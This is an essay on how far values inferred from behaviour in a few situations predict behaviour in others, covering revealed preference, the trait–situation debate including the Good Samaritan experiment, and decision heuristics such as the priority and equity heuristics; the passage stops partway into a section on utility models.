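# How far values inferred from behaviour in a few situations hold in others

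## Values, choices and consistency across situations

Inferring values from behaviour means watching an agent make some choices, concluding what it cares about, and using that to predict its choices elsewhere. Economists do this when they estimate a household's attitude to risk from the insurance it buys. Psychologists do it when they judge a person to be honest, and AI researchers do it when they test a language model on a few tasks before people use it for many others. A value here is an aim that extends beyond the choice being observed. A situation consists of the options, how they are presented, the task, and who else takes part. The inference works only if something about the agent carries over from one situation to the next, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for most of a century about what carries over.

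A shop owner hires a new cashier. On her second day, a customer leaves without his €10 change, and she runs into the street to give it to him while the owner watches. At the end of the month, the owner must decide whether to let her close the shop alone, count the takings and write down the total with nobody to check it. He has to predict how she will act in an empty shop at night from what she did in front of witnesses on a busy afternoon.

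### From choices to utilities

Economists usually start from what is now called revealed preference. In a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their purchases alone, without appeal to unobservable satisfaction. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, her choice reveals a preference for A over B. Samuelson also required that the same shopper not buy B on another day when she could afford A. Someone who buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, at the same prices and with the same money, breaks this consistency condition. An economist cannot tell from her purchases alone whether her taste changed or the situation differed on Tuesday.

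The theory therefore assumes that one set of preferences lies behind all the choices in the data. In *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2011) trace the assumption that people's attitudes to risk are stable and the same in every domain back to Samuelson's paper. They argue that standard utility models in much of economics would not work without this assumption.

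A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a person's choices never run in a circle (A over B, B over C, then C over A), one can describe those choices as maximising a utility function, even if the person calculates nothing. When the outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 2 and 1 describe a preference as well as 200 and 1.

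Real people often choose differently between the same two options on different occasions. Modellers allow for this with a choice rule, a formula that turns utilities into probabilities. The commonest is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(precision × utility):

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)), with the sum taken over all the options b.

Here u is the utility function and β is the precision. When β is zero, the agent picks at random. As β grows, it picks the option with the highest utility more reliably.

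Suppose that returning a customer's money has a utility of 2 for the cashier, that keeping it has a utility of 0.1 per euro, and that her precision is 1. With €10 at stake, the utilities are 2 and 1, and the probability that she returns the money is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With €30 at stake, the utilities are 2 and 3, and the probability falls to 27%, even though her values and precision are the same. If her precision were 3, she would return the €10 about 95% of the time and the €30 about 5% of the time. An owner who had only seen her handle small sums would then confidently expect her to return larger ones, and would usually be wrong. He also couldn't infer her utilities from how often she returned the money, since a 73% rate fits a utility difference of 1 at precision 1 just as well as a difference of 2 at precision one half.

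### What can stay the same

Calling an agent consistent can mean that it behaves alike in different situations, that it uses the same decision process in them, or that it has the same values in them. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, but people easily confuse them because they tend to be true together in ordinary cases.

A cashier might return change in the afternoon because she thinks about the customer's loss, but record the takings correctly at night because a checklist tells her to and she is afraid of losing her job. Her behaviour is equally honest in both settings, but how she decides what to do and what she aims to achieve are different.

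Suppose a cashier weighs costs against benefits in the same way with every customer, except that she gives full weight to the losses of regulars and none to the losses of tourists. Her behaviour varies, and if the value the owner had in mind was "caring about customers", what she cares about varies too.

A cashier could also care equally about every customer all day and still decide and act differently during the lunchtime rush. With three people in the queue, she looks up, notices the forgotten note on the counter and thinks about what to do. With fifteen, she follows the simple rule of serving whoever is next, and the note stays there.

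In the €30 example, process and values both carry over from one situation to another but behaviour does not, a combination that matters a good deal in practice. Hertwig and Gigerenzer similarly argue that a person who always relies on the same heuristic, a decision rule that ignores part of the available information, can look inconsistent because the observer's theory expects stable preferences. Because an outsider sees only behaviour, psychologists began by measuring how far behaviour carries over.

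### Traits and situations

In an early large test of honesty, reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat and steal in a range of settings and compared each child's conduct across them. Summarising the result in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson wrote that a person who was honest in one situation "was not particularly likely to be honest in the next". They also cited a 1963 paper by R. V. Burton that challenged the finding by reconsidering how general honesty is.

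Walter Mischel extended the point from honesty to personality as a whole. Reviewing the existing research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he found that the correlation between a personality measure and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, was rarely more than .3 to .4. Suppose a shop owner sorts cashiers into a more honest and a less honest half, once by their conduct in the afternoon and once by their conduct at night. If the correlation between the two sortings is .3, 65% of the more honest half in the afternoon will also be in the more honest half at night, compared with 50% by chance. An owner who used the afternoon sorting to predict the night one would therefore do better than chance but still misplace about one cashier in three.

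Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is an unreliable measure. A child may be tired on the day of the test, or may not notice the unguarded coins, and such accidents weaken the correlation between any two acts. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over many occasions, the averages agreed across situations much more closely than single acts had. William Fleeson later found a similar pattern by prompting people at random moments to report what they were doing. Each person's conduct varied widely from hour to hour, but their average was very stable.

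Averages help with some predictions more than with others. A long record of afternoons gives the owner a good basis for predicting how much money will go missing in a year of afternoons. It is less useful for predicting what she will do on her first night alone, because that is a single act in a kind of situation the record may not include.

In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer answered Mischel by converting the results of well-known experiments on the power of situations into correlations, the unit in which personality psychologists report their findings. The situational effects also came out at about .3 to .4. So if correlations of that size are too small to matter, situations do not matter much either, contrary to what the critics of traits believed.

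Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had taken his book to deny all consistency. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he later developed a different account of where consistency lies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes. At a summer treatment camp, Mischel and his colleagues recorded how aggressively children behaved when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them, and when an adult counsellor warned them. One child was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when teased, while another reacted quite differently. A child's behaviour across all the situations forms a profile of "if this situation, then that behaviour", and Mischel and Shoda held that this profile is what remains stable. On their model, a person's behaviour should change with the situation even if their personality stays the same.

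An if-then profile is a better guide for the owner than an average, provided he knows which features of a situation belong in the "if". Mischel distinguished the features an outsider would use to describe a situation, such as its time and place, from those that have meaning for the person in it. A man who becomes defensive when criticised may do so both at the bowling alley and at the office, though the settings look very different. The cashier's one chase into the street fits several explanations. She may have acted because the money was not hers, which is just as true of the takings at night. Or she may have acted because she saw a customer about to lose out, or because the owner was watching, and neither would be true on the night shift.

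Some psychologists doubted that the model added much to common sense. In a 1999 commentary, John Johnson objected that the model gives desires, beliefs and abilities new technical names but explains no more than the old names did. That may be a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not challenge the evidence that children differ in their profiles.

### The seminary experiment

In December 1970, Darley and Batson ran the most famous demonstration that a small change of situation can alter behaviour. They gave questionnaires on religious attitudes to 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary and brought 47 of them back for individual sessions. They analysed the data from 40, excluding four students who had become suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong.

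An assistant asked each student to prepare a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs suited to seminary graduates, others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed by. The assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some that they were late and should hurry, others that the room was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. A man sat slumped in a doorway in the alley between the buildings with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by.

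Among the students with time to spare, 63% offered direct or indirect help, compared with 45% of those in the middle condition and 10% of those in a hurry. Several times, a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man in the doorway.

Nearly every account of the experiment gives these percentages, usually without the numbers behind them. Since 16 of the 40 students helped, the percentages correspond to five students out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten. Groups this small give only rough estimates of the true rates. The usual 95% interval runs from about 24% to 91% for five out of eight, and from almost zero to about 45% for one out of ten. Hurry probably did reduce helping, but these results are not good grounds for expecting a sixfold difference in another group of students.

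The topic of the talk had no statistically significant effect on helping, and Darley and Batson took this as a difficulty for theories on which people help because a norm of helping is on their minds. But 53% of the students due to speak on the parable helped, against 29% of the others. The small sample matters even more here, because with a gap that large, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the topic made no difference. Darley and Batson also note that the gap is in the direction the norm theory predicts.

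In Darley and Batson's study, none of the three measures of religiosity predicted whether a student would help, but among the 16 who did, one measure was associated with how they helped. Students who saw religion as an open-ended search for meaning tended to offer tentative help and to accept the man's assurance that he was all right. Those with strongly orthodox beliefs more often refused to leave him and pressed coffee or religious counsel on him. Darley and Batson suggest that personality shows more in *how* a person helps than in the instant decision to stop. This is a sensible explanation, but only a suggestion, because the pattern comes from a post hoc analysis of 16 people.

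Expressed as a correlation, the effect of hurry was −.37 with whether a student helped and −.42 with how much. These correlations are close in size to the upper limit Mischel had set for traits.

Later research supports the direction of the effect more than its size. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several earlier studies in which people short of time helped less, and reports that people were more willing to help when they did not regard time given to others as time lost to themselves. *Who helps the samaritan?* describes a looser replication of the religious half of the experiment, in which Christian undergraduates read kindly verses attributed to the Bible, kindly verses attributed to American statesmen, or unrelated quotations, and then had a chance to pick up dropped envelopes. Nobody in that experiment was running late. There still seems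 to be no large direct replication of the hurry comparison.

Interviews afterwards partly explain why hurried students passed the man in the alley without stopping. Almost all of the hurried students recalled him and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help. Some had not worked this out as they passed, so they never faced a moral decision. Others seem to have noticed and gone on, and they arrived visibly anxious. The experimenter was relying on them to be somewhere, and Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". The same behaviour within the hurried group therefore came from at least two different processes, and neither shows that these students cared less about a sick man than the unhurried ones did.

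### Are traits local?

Philosophers took up the experiment some decades later. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) wrote that behaviour is "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance", and his first illustration was the hurried passers-by. He argued against global traits, which he defined as traits that show themselves reliably both over repeated trials of similar situations and across widely different ones. He accepted that people are reliable over similar situations, but thought the experiments were evidence against reliability across different ones. If most people had compassion as a global trait, he argued, they would help where compassion calls for help, whatever the trivial details of the day, and most people do not.

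Doris concluded that most people's traits are local, meaning confined to narrow types of situation. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, illustrates this view with a person who has courage when sailing in rough weather rather than courage in general. Similarly, the owner could conclude only that his cashier is honest about customers' change in the daytime. Doris has repeatedly said that character traits exist, though critics have often taken him to deny it.

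Other researchers have had trouble replicating some of the evidence that behaviour depends on the situation, including a study in which 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. Another study found that 70% of people who were alone when they heard a woman fall in the next room tried to help her, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about 91% of them. An average of about 16 bystanders were present, though, so most individuals still did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* acknowledges the concerns about replication but still treats the general sensitivity of behaviour to situations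 as well established, because many lines of research support it and few people in the debate contest it.

The main reply to Doris accepts that behaviour varies between situations but denies that this counts against character. Robert Adams and Rachana Kamtekar argue that good people ought to act differently in different circumstances, because circumstances change what they have reason to do. A student who has promised to be somewhere has a reason to keep walking that an unhurried student lacks. Kamtekar adds that one should judge consistency by the person's own outlook, including her goals and plans, so conduct that looks erratic to an observer can make sense to the person herself.

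The reply fits the students who noticed the man and felt torn, but not those who never took in that he might need help, since they were not weighing anything. Nor would anybody give finding a dime in a phone booth as a reason for helping. Many defenders of virtue prefer to say that real virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought. That keeps virtue as an ideal but concedes Doris's point about most of the people an observer is likely to meet. Even where Kamtekar is right, a consistency that appears only from the agent's own point of view helps an observer predict her behaviour only if he already knows a lot about that point of view.

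Doris has since restated his case in terms of effect sizes. According to Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, Doris now argues that personality measures correlate with behaviour across situations at .3 or less, which is too low to establish robust traits. Romero finds the overall view persuasive but objects to Doris calling such correlations "small to medium", since a correlation of .1 can matter greatly when the outcome is suicide. He thinks Doris could make a better argument that personality influences behaviour less than people expect and situations influence it more, but he says that making it properly requires measuring what people expect.

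A little evidence of that kind comes from *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error* (Pietromonaco and Nisbett, 1982). People read about the seminary experiment and then predicted helping in similar situations, to test whether they would now treat hurry as important. The subtitle includes the phrase "weak generalizations", which suggests that even readers who knew the result made limited use of it in new cases.

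### Two accounts of the variation

None of this establishes which internal processes make an agent's behaviour vary. Hertwig and Gigerenzer propose explaining the variation by decision rules instead of preferences, while economists have more commonly kept the utility function and added adjustable parameters.

On the heuristic account, an agent applies a set of simple decision rules in environments with different payoffs, probabilities and links between actions and results. The same rule can then produce cautious or generous behaviour in one environment and the opposite in another, with no stable preference behind either.

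On the utility account, an agent weighs outcomes by a utility function with situation-specific parameters, such as its degree of risk aversion or the weight it gives to another person's loss. To predict a choice in a new situation, an observer has to know which parameters stay the same and how the others change.

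## Heuristics that produce different behaviour in different environments

A cashier who always copies the most senior person in the shop will count the change carefully when working with a careful manager, but not with a careless one. An owner who compared the two shifts might conclude that the cashier has no settled standards, though she followed the same rule both times. Hertwig and Gigerenzer make a general argument from cases like this in *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*.

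A decision rule takes features of the environment as input, so a person who always follows the same rule will act differently where those features differ. Different behaviour in different environments is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the person has changed.

A single example is enough to prove that a fixed rule can produce different behaviour in different environments. But this gives heuristics no advantage over utilities, since the cashier who would usually return €10 and keep €30 had a fixed utility function. Hertwig and Gigerenzer go further and argue that psychologists should replace the concept of preferences with that of heuristics. In their view, the mistake is to assume that people have preferences at all, "whether stable, probabilistic, or of another kind". Whether they are right depends on evidence of how well heuristics predict what people do. They claim that a heuristic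 can predict exactly when the apparent inconsistencies will occur, whereas utility theorists tend to add another parameter after finding them.

Behaviour can also vary because a person changes rules. A cashier might think about each customer's loss on a quiet afternoon but serve whoever is next in the lunchtime rush. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a person's stock of heuristics the adaptive toolbox, and expect people to use different ones in different environments. If the cashier has only one rule, the owner can learn it in the afternoons and work out what she will do on the night shift from what that shift is like. If she switches, he also has to know what makes her switch, and the afternoons may have shown him only one of her rules. The argument that variation does not imply a varying agent applies most directly to the cashier with one rule, because a cashier who switches does vary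 in how she decides, even if whatever makes her switch stays the same.

### The priority heuristic

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's main example is a rule for choosing between gambles, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006). For gambles that can only win money, it has three parts:

- Search rule: compare the minimum gains, then the probabilities of the minimum gains, then the maximum gains.
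- Stopping rule: stop at the minimum gains if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer. Otherwise, stop at the probabilities if they differ by at least ten percentage points.
- Decision rule: choose the gamble that is better on the point where the search stopped, meaning the one with the higher gain or with the lower probability of the minimum gain.

Suppose someone must choose between a 5% chance of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, and 5 for sure. She first compares the minimum gains, 0 and 5. They differ by less than a tenth of the maximum gain, 100, so she then compares the probabilities of getting those minimums, which are 95% for the gamble and 100% for the sure option. That difference is also too small, so she compares the maximum gains, 100 and 5, and takes the gamble.

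Both options are worth 5 on average, so an observer would call her risk-seeking. Offered a 95% chance of 100 or 95 for sure, she would stop at the minimum gains, since 0 and 95 are far apart, and take the sure 95, which would make her look risk-averse. For losses, she follows the same steps but compares minimum and maximum losses and prefers the smaller.

| Choice | What decides it | Option chosen | Apparent attitude to risk |
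|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100, or 5 for sure | Maximum gain (100 or 5) | Gamble | Seeking |
| 95% chance of winning 100, or 95 for sure | Minimum gain (0 or 95) | Sure gain | Averse |
| 5% chance of losing 100, or a sure loss of 5 | Maximum loss (100 or 5) | Sure loss | Averse |
| 95% chance of losing 100, or a sure loss of 95 | Minimum loss (0 or 95) | Gamble | Seeking |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, and Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and Craig Fox found it in people's choices well before anyone proposed the priority heuristic. For example, the median person in their data valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. The heuristic produces all four attitudes with no adjustable numbers, while cumulative prospect theory, the best-known utility model of the pattern, has five.

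The heuristic also predicts the probability at which choices should change. When someone chooses between a chance of winning 100 and the average value of that gamble for sure, the rule favours the gamble at any probability below 10% and the sure gain from 10% upwards. An observer who had seen only her choices at 2% and 5% would conclude that she likes risk, and would wrongly expect her to gamble at higher probabilities too, when the rule favours the sure gain at all those from 10% upwards.

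Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of comparisons partly on earlier research suggesting that people care more about outcomes than about probabilities and try above all to avoid the worst outcome. To decide what came second, they gave 41 students in Linz four pairs of gambles with equal minimum gains. In one pair, 88% chose a 50% chance of €500 over a 10% chance of €2,500. Across the four pairs, an average of 81% chose the gamble that was less likely to pay nothing, so the researchers put the probability of the minimum gain ahead of the maximum gain. The rule is meant to predict what most people choose, so anyone forecasting one particular person's choices would first have to check that she uses it.

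The rule predicts some choices that fit no utility function. For example, a person might compare a 30% chance of 50, a 36% chance of 45 and a 42% chance of 40, each paying nothing otherwise. The minimum gains are all zero, so she compares the probabilities of winning nothing. These differ by only six percentage points between the first and second gambles, and between the second and third, so in each pair she chooses the larger prize. Between the first and third they differ by 12 points, which is enough to make her choose the 40. She therefore prefers 50 to 45, 45 to 40 and 40 to 50, and no assignment of utilities to the three gambles can match this cycle.

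The heuristic still involves values. It assumes that the person prefers more money to less, and someone who always looks at the minimum gain first could fairly be said to care most about the worst that can happen. But it doesn't require a fixed degree of risk aversion. An observer who looked for one would find risk-seeking in two rows of the table and risk aversion in the other two, even though the person was trying to get more money and avoid bad outcomes in all four.

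The priority heuristic works only on stated probabilities. People who have to learn about two options by trying them have no stated probabilities to compare, and in those choices the fourfold pattern reverses. Hertwig and Gigerenzer accept that the heuristic cannot explain this reversal and that no heuristic covers every kind of choice.

### Equal shares and unequal totals

Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway (2002), in *Parental Investment*, studied what happens when parents follow an equity heuristic, dividing whatever they have equally among their children at any given time. Suppose parents have 12 units of care to give each year and support each child for 18 years. If they have two children three years apart, the elder receives 36 units during three years alone with them and 90 units during 15 years of half shares, a total of 126. The younger also receives 126, from 15 years of half shares followed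 by three years alone.

With a third child three years after the second, the totals are no longer equal:

| Years since the first birth | Units per child per year | First child | Second child | Third child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 12 | 36 | | |
| 3 to 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | |
| 6 to 18 | 4 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 18 to 21 | 6 | | 18 | 18 |
| 21 to 24 | 12 | | | 36 |
| Total | | 102 | 84 | 102 |

The middle child gets 18 units less because she never has her parents to herself. The gap would be 6 units if the births were one year apart and 54 if they were nine years apart. With longer intervals the gap shrinks, because the eldest has grown up before the youngest is born and the middle child has some time alone with her parents.

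Which child seems to be the favourite also depends on the age at which the children are compared. In their first year of life, the three children get 12, 6 and 4 units, so the eldest does best. In their last year of support, they get 4, 6 and 12, so the youngest does best. A visitor who spent an evening with the family would see equal treatment and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect equal totals. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the parents cared less for the middle child.

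To test the prediction about totals, Hertwig and colleagues searched several databases and found one suitable study. The economist Peter Lindert had used surveys of how 1,296 families in Syracuse, New York, spent their time in 1967 and 1968 to estimate how much care each child received over 18 years. In every group of families with three or more children, middle-born children had received less than the first and the last. In families with two children, birth order made no difference. The results did not match the heuristic exactly, since in families with four children the second child received less than the third.

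Lindert estimated the totals with a statistical model of how care varied with the number and ages of the children at home, rather than by following the children for 18 years. The finding is compatible with the equity heuristic but doesn't single it out, because most ways of dividing care that give a child less while siblings are at home would give a middle child less in total than the oldest and youngest. More direct evidence on whether parents divide care equally is mixed. In one study that Hertwig and colleagues cite, only one mother in three said she gave each of her children similar attention.

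Economists would explain the same behaviour by parents' preferences. *Not Playing Favorites*, by Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani, for example, distinguishes parents who invest in their children for the highest return from parents who dislike inequality between siblings. Parents who dislike unequal totals would give the middle child something extra to make up for her position, whereas parents who dislike unequal treatment on any given day would produce the same 102, 84 and 102 as the equity heuristic. A utility function can therefore reproduce the heuristic's results if the economist has worked out which kind of inequality the parents dislike.

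### Defaults and moral behaviour

About 12% of Germans sign up to donate their organs after death, while 99.9% of Austrians count as potential donors. In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that people in both countries follow the same rule: if there is a default, do nothing about it. Germans have to opt in to become donors, whereas Austrians are donors unless they opt out. Differences in character between two neighbouring countries could hardly explain so large a gap. A lack of information does not seem to explain it either, since the Dutch authorities sent 12 million letters about donation in a country of 16 million people, with practically no effect.

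Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found in an online experiment that defaults affected people's choices even when changing the default took no more effort than keeping it. They asked Americans to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when being a donor was the default, and about half that share when it was not. Among those who had no default, a large majority chose to donate.

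Most people in that last group were willing to donate when there was no default, so a low rate under an opt-in default is poor evidence that people do not care about those who need organs. Likewise, Austria's rate of 99.9% is poor evidence of generosity, since most Austrians have never done anything that shows a choice. Defaults also affect actual transplants much less than they affect the number of potential donors. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that countries with an opt-out law have donation rates 25–30% higher than other countries, after allowing for other influences such as fatal road accidents.

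These comparisons are between different groups of people, and none tracks the same person under different defaults. People seem to follow the default rule on much more than moral questions. When New Jersey and Pennsylvania offered drivers the same two kinds of car insurance with opposite defaults, 30% in New Jersey and 79% in Pennsylvania bought the more expensive kind. But as Gigerenzer admits, nobody knows whether the people who follow the default on moral questions are the same people who follow it elsewhere. Without that knowledge, one can predict how a population will respond to a new default but not how a particular person will.

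Gigerenzer thinks that much moral behaviour comes from rules like this one, which also coordinate groups in non-moral matters. He lists imitating the majority of one's peers, dividing things equally, and tit-for-tat (being kind at first, then copying the other person's last move). Imitation can lead the same person to give to charity or to discriminate against a minority. Tit-for-tat produces a long and happy marriage with a kind partner, but a nasty one with a partner who is always nasty. He concludes that such heuristics are good or bad only in relation to an environment.

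This is a moral version of what Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, call ecological rationality, which is how well a strategy is adapted to its environment on a measure such as profit or accuracy. They accept that heuristics are usually inferior when all the options, consequences and probabilities are known, but simple rules can do better when some of these are unknown. For example, an investor who spreads money equally over 50 assets would do better than one who calculates the optimal portfolio from past returns, unless the second had about 500 years of data.

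Judging how well a heuristic works requires a measure of success. Everyone agrees on one for investment, but for moral questions Gigerenzer says that his theory does not specify what people's goals should be. One could also object that a person who would turn cruel under a cruel boss already has a fault, even if she never has such a boss. On Gigerenzer's view, a good record shows only that her rule has suited her surroundings so far. For example, a cashier who copies honest colleagues has the same record as one who would be honest alone, and the owner cannot tell them apart until the colleagues change or go home.

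### Evidence against the priority heuristic

The case for replacing preferences with heuristics relies heavily on the priority heuristic, the most criticised of these rules. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that it predicted choices at least as well as the rival models on several sets of gambles, and that people took longer when the rule required more comparisons. Michael Birnbaum replied that the rival models did as well or better once he had estimated their parameters properly. He also found that the heuristic predicted choices poorly for gambles with three possible outcomes instead of two. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch designed gambles for which the theories' predictions differed more, and prospect theory was often more accurate than the heuristic.

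Other critics tested the steps of the rule. If one comparison settles a choice, the time a person takes should not depend on whether the remaining comparisons point the same way. Benjamin Hilbig found that it did, which suggests that people take in more of the information than the stopping rule allows.

In a 2008 reply to Birnbaum and other critics, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig agreed that the heuristic does badly on some sets of gambles. They said that this is true of every strategy, and that people use this one when a choice is difficult, meaning that the options have similar expected values. They also complained that some critics had fitted the rival models to the same data that the heuristic had to predict without any fitting.

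The complaint about fitting is fair, and later tests can avoid the problem by using new choices. Restricting the claim to difficult choices makes it more plausible, but a person would then seem to need the expected values to know whether to use a rule that spares her from calculating them. A rough impression might be enough. According to *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, people who made trade-offs in easy choices could have done so with simple comparisons. Participants who thought aloud in an earlier study often made remarks such as that $900 is a lot more than $125, and seldom calculated an expected value.

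Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025), in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, used data from an older experiment with 100 people to test whether the heuristic carries over to a slightly different task. Each person had to play a gamble once and could then choose whether to play it again. People planned the second choice in advance, made it again after seeing the result of the first gamble, and often did not keep to their plan.

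The original heuristic cannot explain this, because the two choices are identical. Fisher and colleagues therefore assumed that people add the result of the first gamble to the possible results of the second, but only after they learn the first result. Suppose the gamble is an even chance of winning or losing 100. Before the first gamble, a person compares the second gamble's worst outcome, −100, with a certain 0 and plans to stop after the first. If she then loses 100, playing again would leave her at 0 or −200, and stopping would leave her at −100. None of these is a gain, so she now compares the smallest possible losses, 0 if she plays and 100 if she stops, and plays again.

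The extended rule illustrates how a fixed process can reverse a person's decision. But people took the second gamble more often than it predicted, and a version that allowed for individual differences did worse than a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory. Fisher and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether the heuristic can account for two-stage choices. They had to add an assumption to apply it to these choices, so the fault could lie in that assumption rather than in the original heuristic. Still, a rule that needs new assumptions for such a small change of task gives an observer little help with larger changes.

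The failure of one heuristic does not refute the general account, because people may use others. But this possibility makes it more important to specify which heuristics people use and when.

### How people select a rule

Gigerenzer describes two ways in which the environment affects the choice of heuristic. It can rule some out, as when there is no default to follow or no peers to imitate. It can also make one of the remaining heuristics more likely, but his account of this is often vague. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people had to choose between following the experimenter's instructions to give electric shocks and copying another participant who refused to go on. With the refusing participant there, 63% continued, compared with 70% without. Gigerenzer says that two heuristics were in conflict, but an observer could not have used his account to predict that most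 people would obey.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a more exact answer in 2006, called strategy selection learning. Each strategy has a strength, and a person uses it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. Whatever she earns with a strategy adds to its strength. If two strategies each have a strength of 10, she is equally likely to use either. If she uses one and earns 10, its strength rises to 20 and her chance of using it next time rises to two in three.

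On this theory, two people with the same toolbox and the same goals can behave differently because different rules have worked for them. Someone entering a new environment would start with habits from the old one and change them only after seeing the results. The owner would therefore need to know where his cashier had worked before, and he could predict her later conduct better from her fiftieth night working alone than from her first few.

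Many heuristics in the toolbox require people to check pieces of information in a particular order, such as the most reliable first, and people also have to learn that order. In the two experiments reported in *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox*, people learned something about how useful each piece of information was when the differences in usefulness were large. They were worse at separating how often a piece of information was right from how often it pointed to an answer at all. Two people trying to follow the same heuristic could therefore check the information in different orders and reach different decisions.

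Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, derived the best decision rule for an environment by taking into account the effort of thinking. They gave people six gambles whose payoffs depended on which of four outcomes occurred. People could see the probability of each outcome but usually had to pay a fee to uncover each payoff. A computer program then searched for the policy that would earn the most points after fees, treating every step as a decision between uncovering another payoff and stopping to choose a gamble.

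When information was free, the program usually uncovered almost all of it. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, it more often looked only at the payoffs for that outcome, a heuristic psychologists already knew as take-the-best. It also found rules that nobody had described before, including one that looks at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops at the first gamble that is good enough. The program used this rule more often as the fees rose.

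Krueger and colleagues tested 2,368 people in 50 environments, and the participants' use of these rules mostly changed in the directions the program had predicted. On average, they earned 57% as many points as the program, and 63% of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong strategy, most often gambling without looking at anything. Because each person took part in only one environment, the results show that groups of people in different environments use different rules, which is a little weaker than showing that one person switches between them.

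This research answers much of the complaint about selection, but it does not support doing without preferences. The program always had the same aim, to earn as many points as possible after costs, and it changed rules because the environment changed. If people are like this, the aim carries over to new situations, but the heuristic may not. In the experiment, Krueger and colleagues knew the aim because they had set the payments. Elsewhere, an observer would have to infer the aim together with how hard the person finds thinking, because someone who looks at little information may find thinking hard or may not care much about the result.

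### Toolboxes that fit too much

A toolbox of heuristics also risks being able to explain any choice after the fact. Suppose it contains one rule for choosing the gamble with the highest minimum gain and another for choosing the gamble with the highest maximum. When the two rules disagree about a pair of gambles, either choice fits one of them. The toolbox therefore can't predict the choice unless its defender says in advance which rule the person will use.

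Hertwig and Gigerenzer make a similar complaint about utility models, which can absorb new inconsistencies by adding parameters. Most individual heuristics have no parameters to adjust, but a theorist has the same kind of freedom in choosing among them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer do rule out one easy use of that freedom, which is to say that cautious people choose the minimum rule from the toolbox and bold people the maximum rule. This would bring back risk preferences in another form. It also implies that each person should keep to one of the two rules, and the data that Brandstätter and colleagues analysed do not support this.

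It can be hard to identify a person's heuristic even when they always use the same one. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, simulated people who used the minimum rule to choose between the gambles in each of 50 pairs, but who made errors in reading the payoffs. They then checked which of eight rules, including the minimum rule, matched the most choices. When the errors averaged about 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the minimum rule came first or tied for first in 86% of the simulations. When the errors were about 20 points, it did so in only 50%, and the priority heuristic did so in 38%.

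Spiliopoulos and Hertwig recommend giving heuristics a choice rule that allows for errors. For the minimum rule, they suggest the softmax formula, with each gamble's minimum gain in place of its utility. A person would then choose the gamble with the higher minimum more reliably as the difference between the minimums grew. This makes the heuristic easier to test fairly, but also makes it formally the same as a utility model in which a gamble's utility is its minimum gain.

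*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a heuristic in which a person finds the feature on which two options differ most and chooses the option that is better on that feature. She never works out what either option is worth to her, yet under many conditions she makes the choices that a utility model would predict. In those conditions, an observer could not tell from her choices alone whether she had compared the options' worth.

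## Utility models whose parameters depend on the situation

A homeowner who buys both fire insurance and a lottery ticket pays to get rid of one risk and to take on another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer would look for a decision rule that leads to both purchases. Most economists would write down a utility function for her, and if one set of parameter values did not fit both purchases, they might let her risk aversion differ between insurance and lotteries. Whether this helps predict her next decision depends on how they assume her risk aversion varies.

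### Three utility functions

In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a power function for utility, the model is:

EU = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η)

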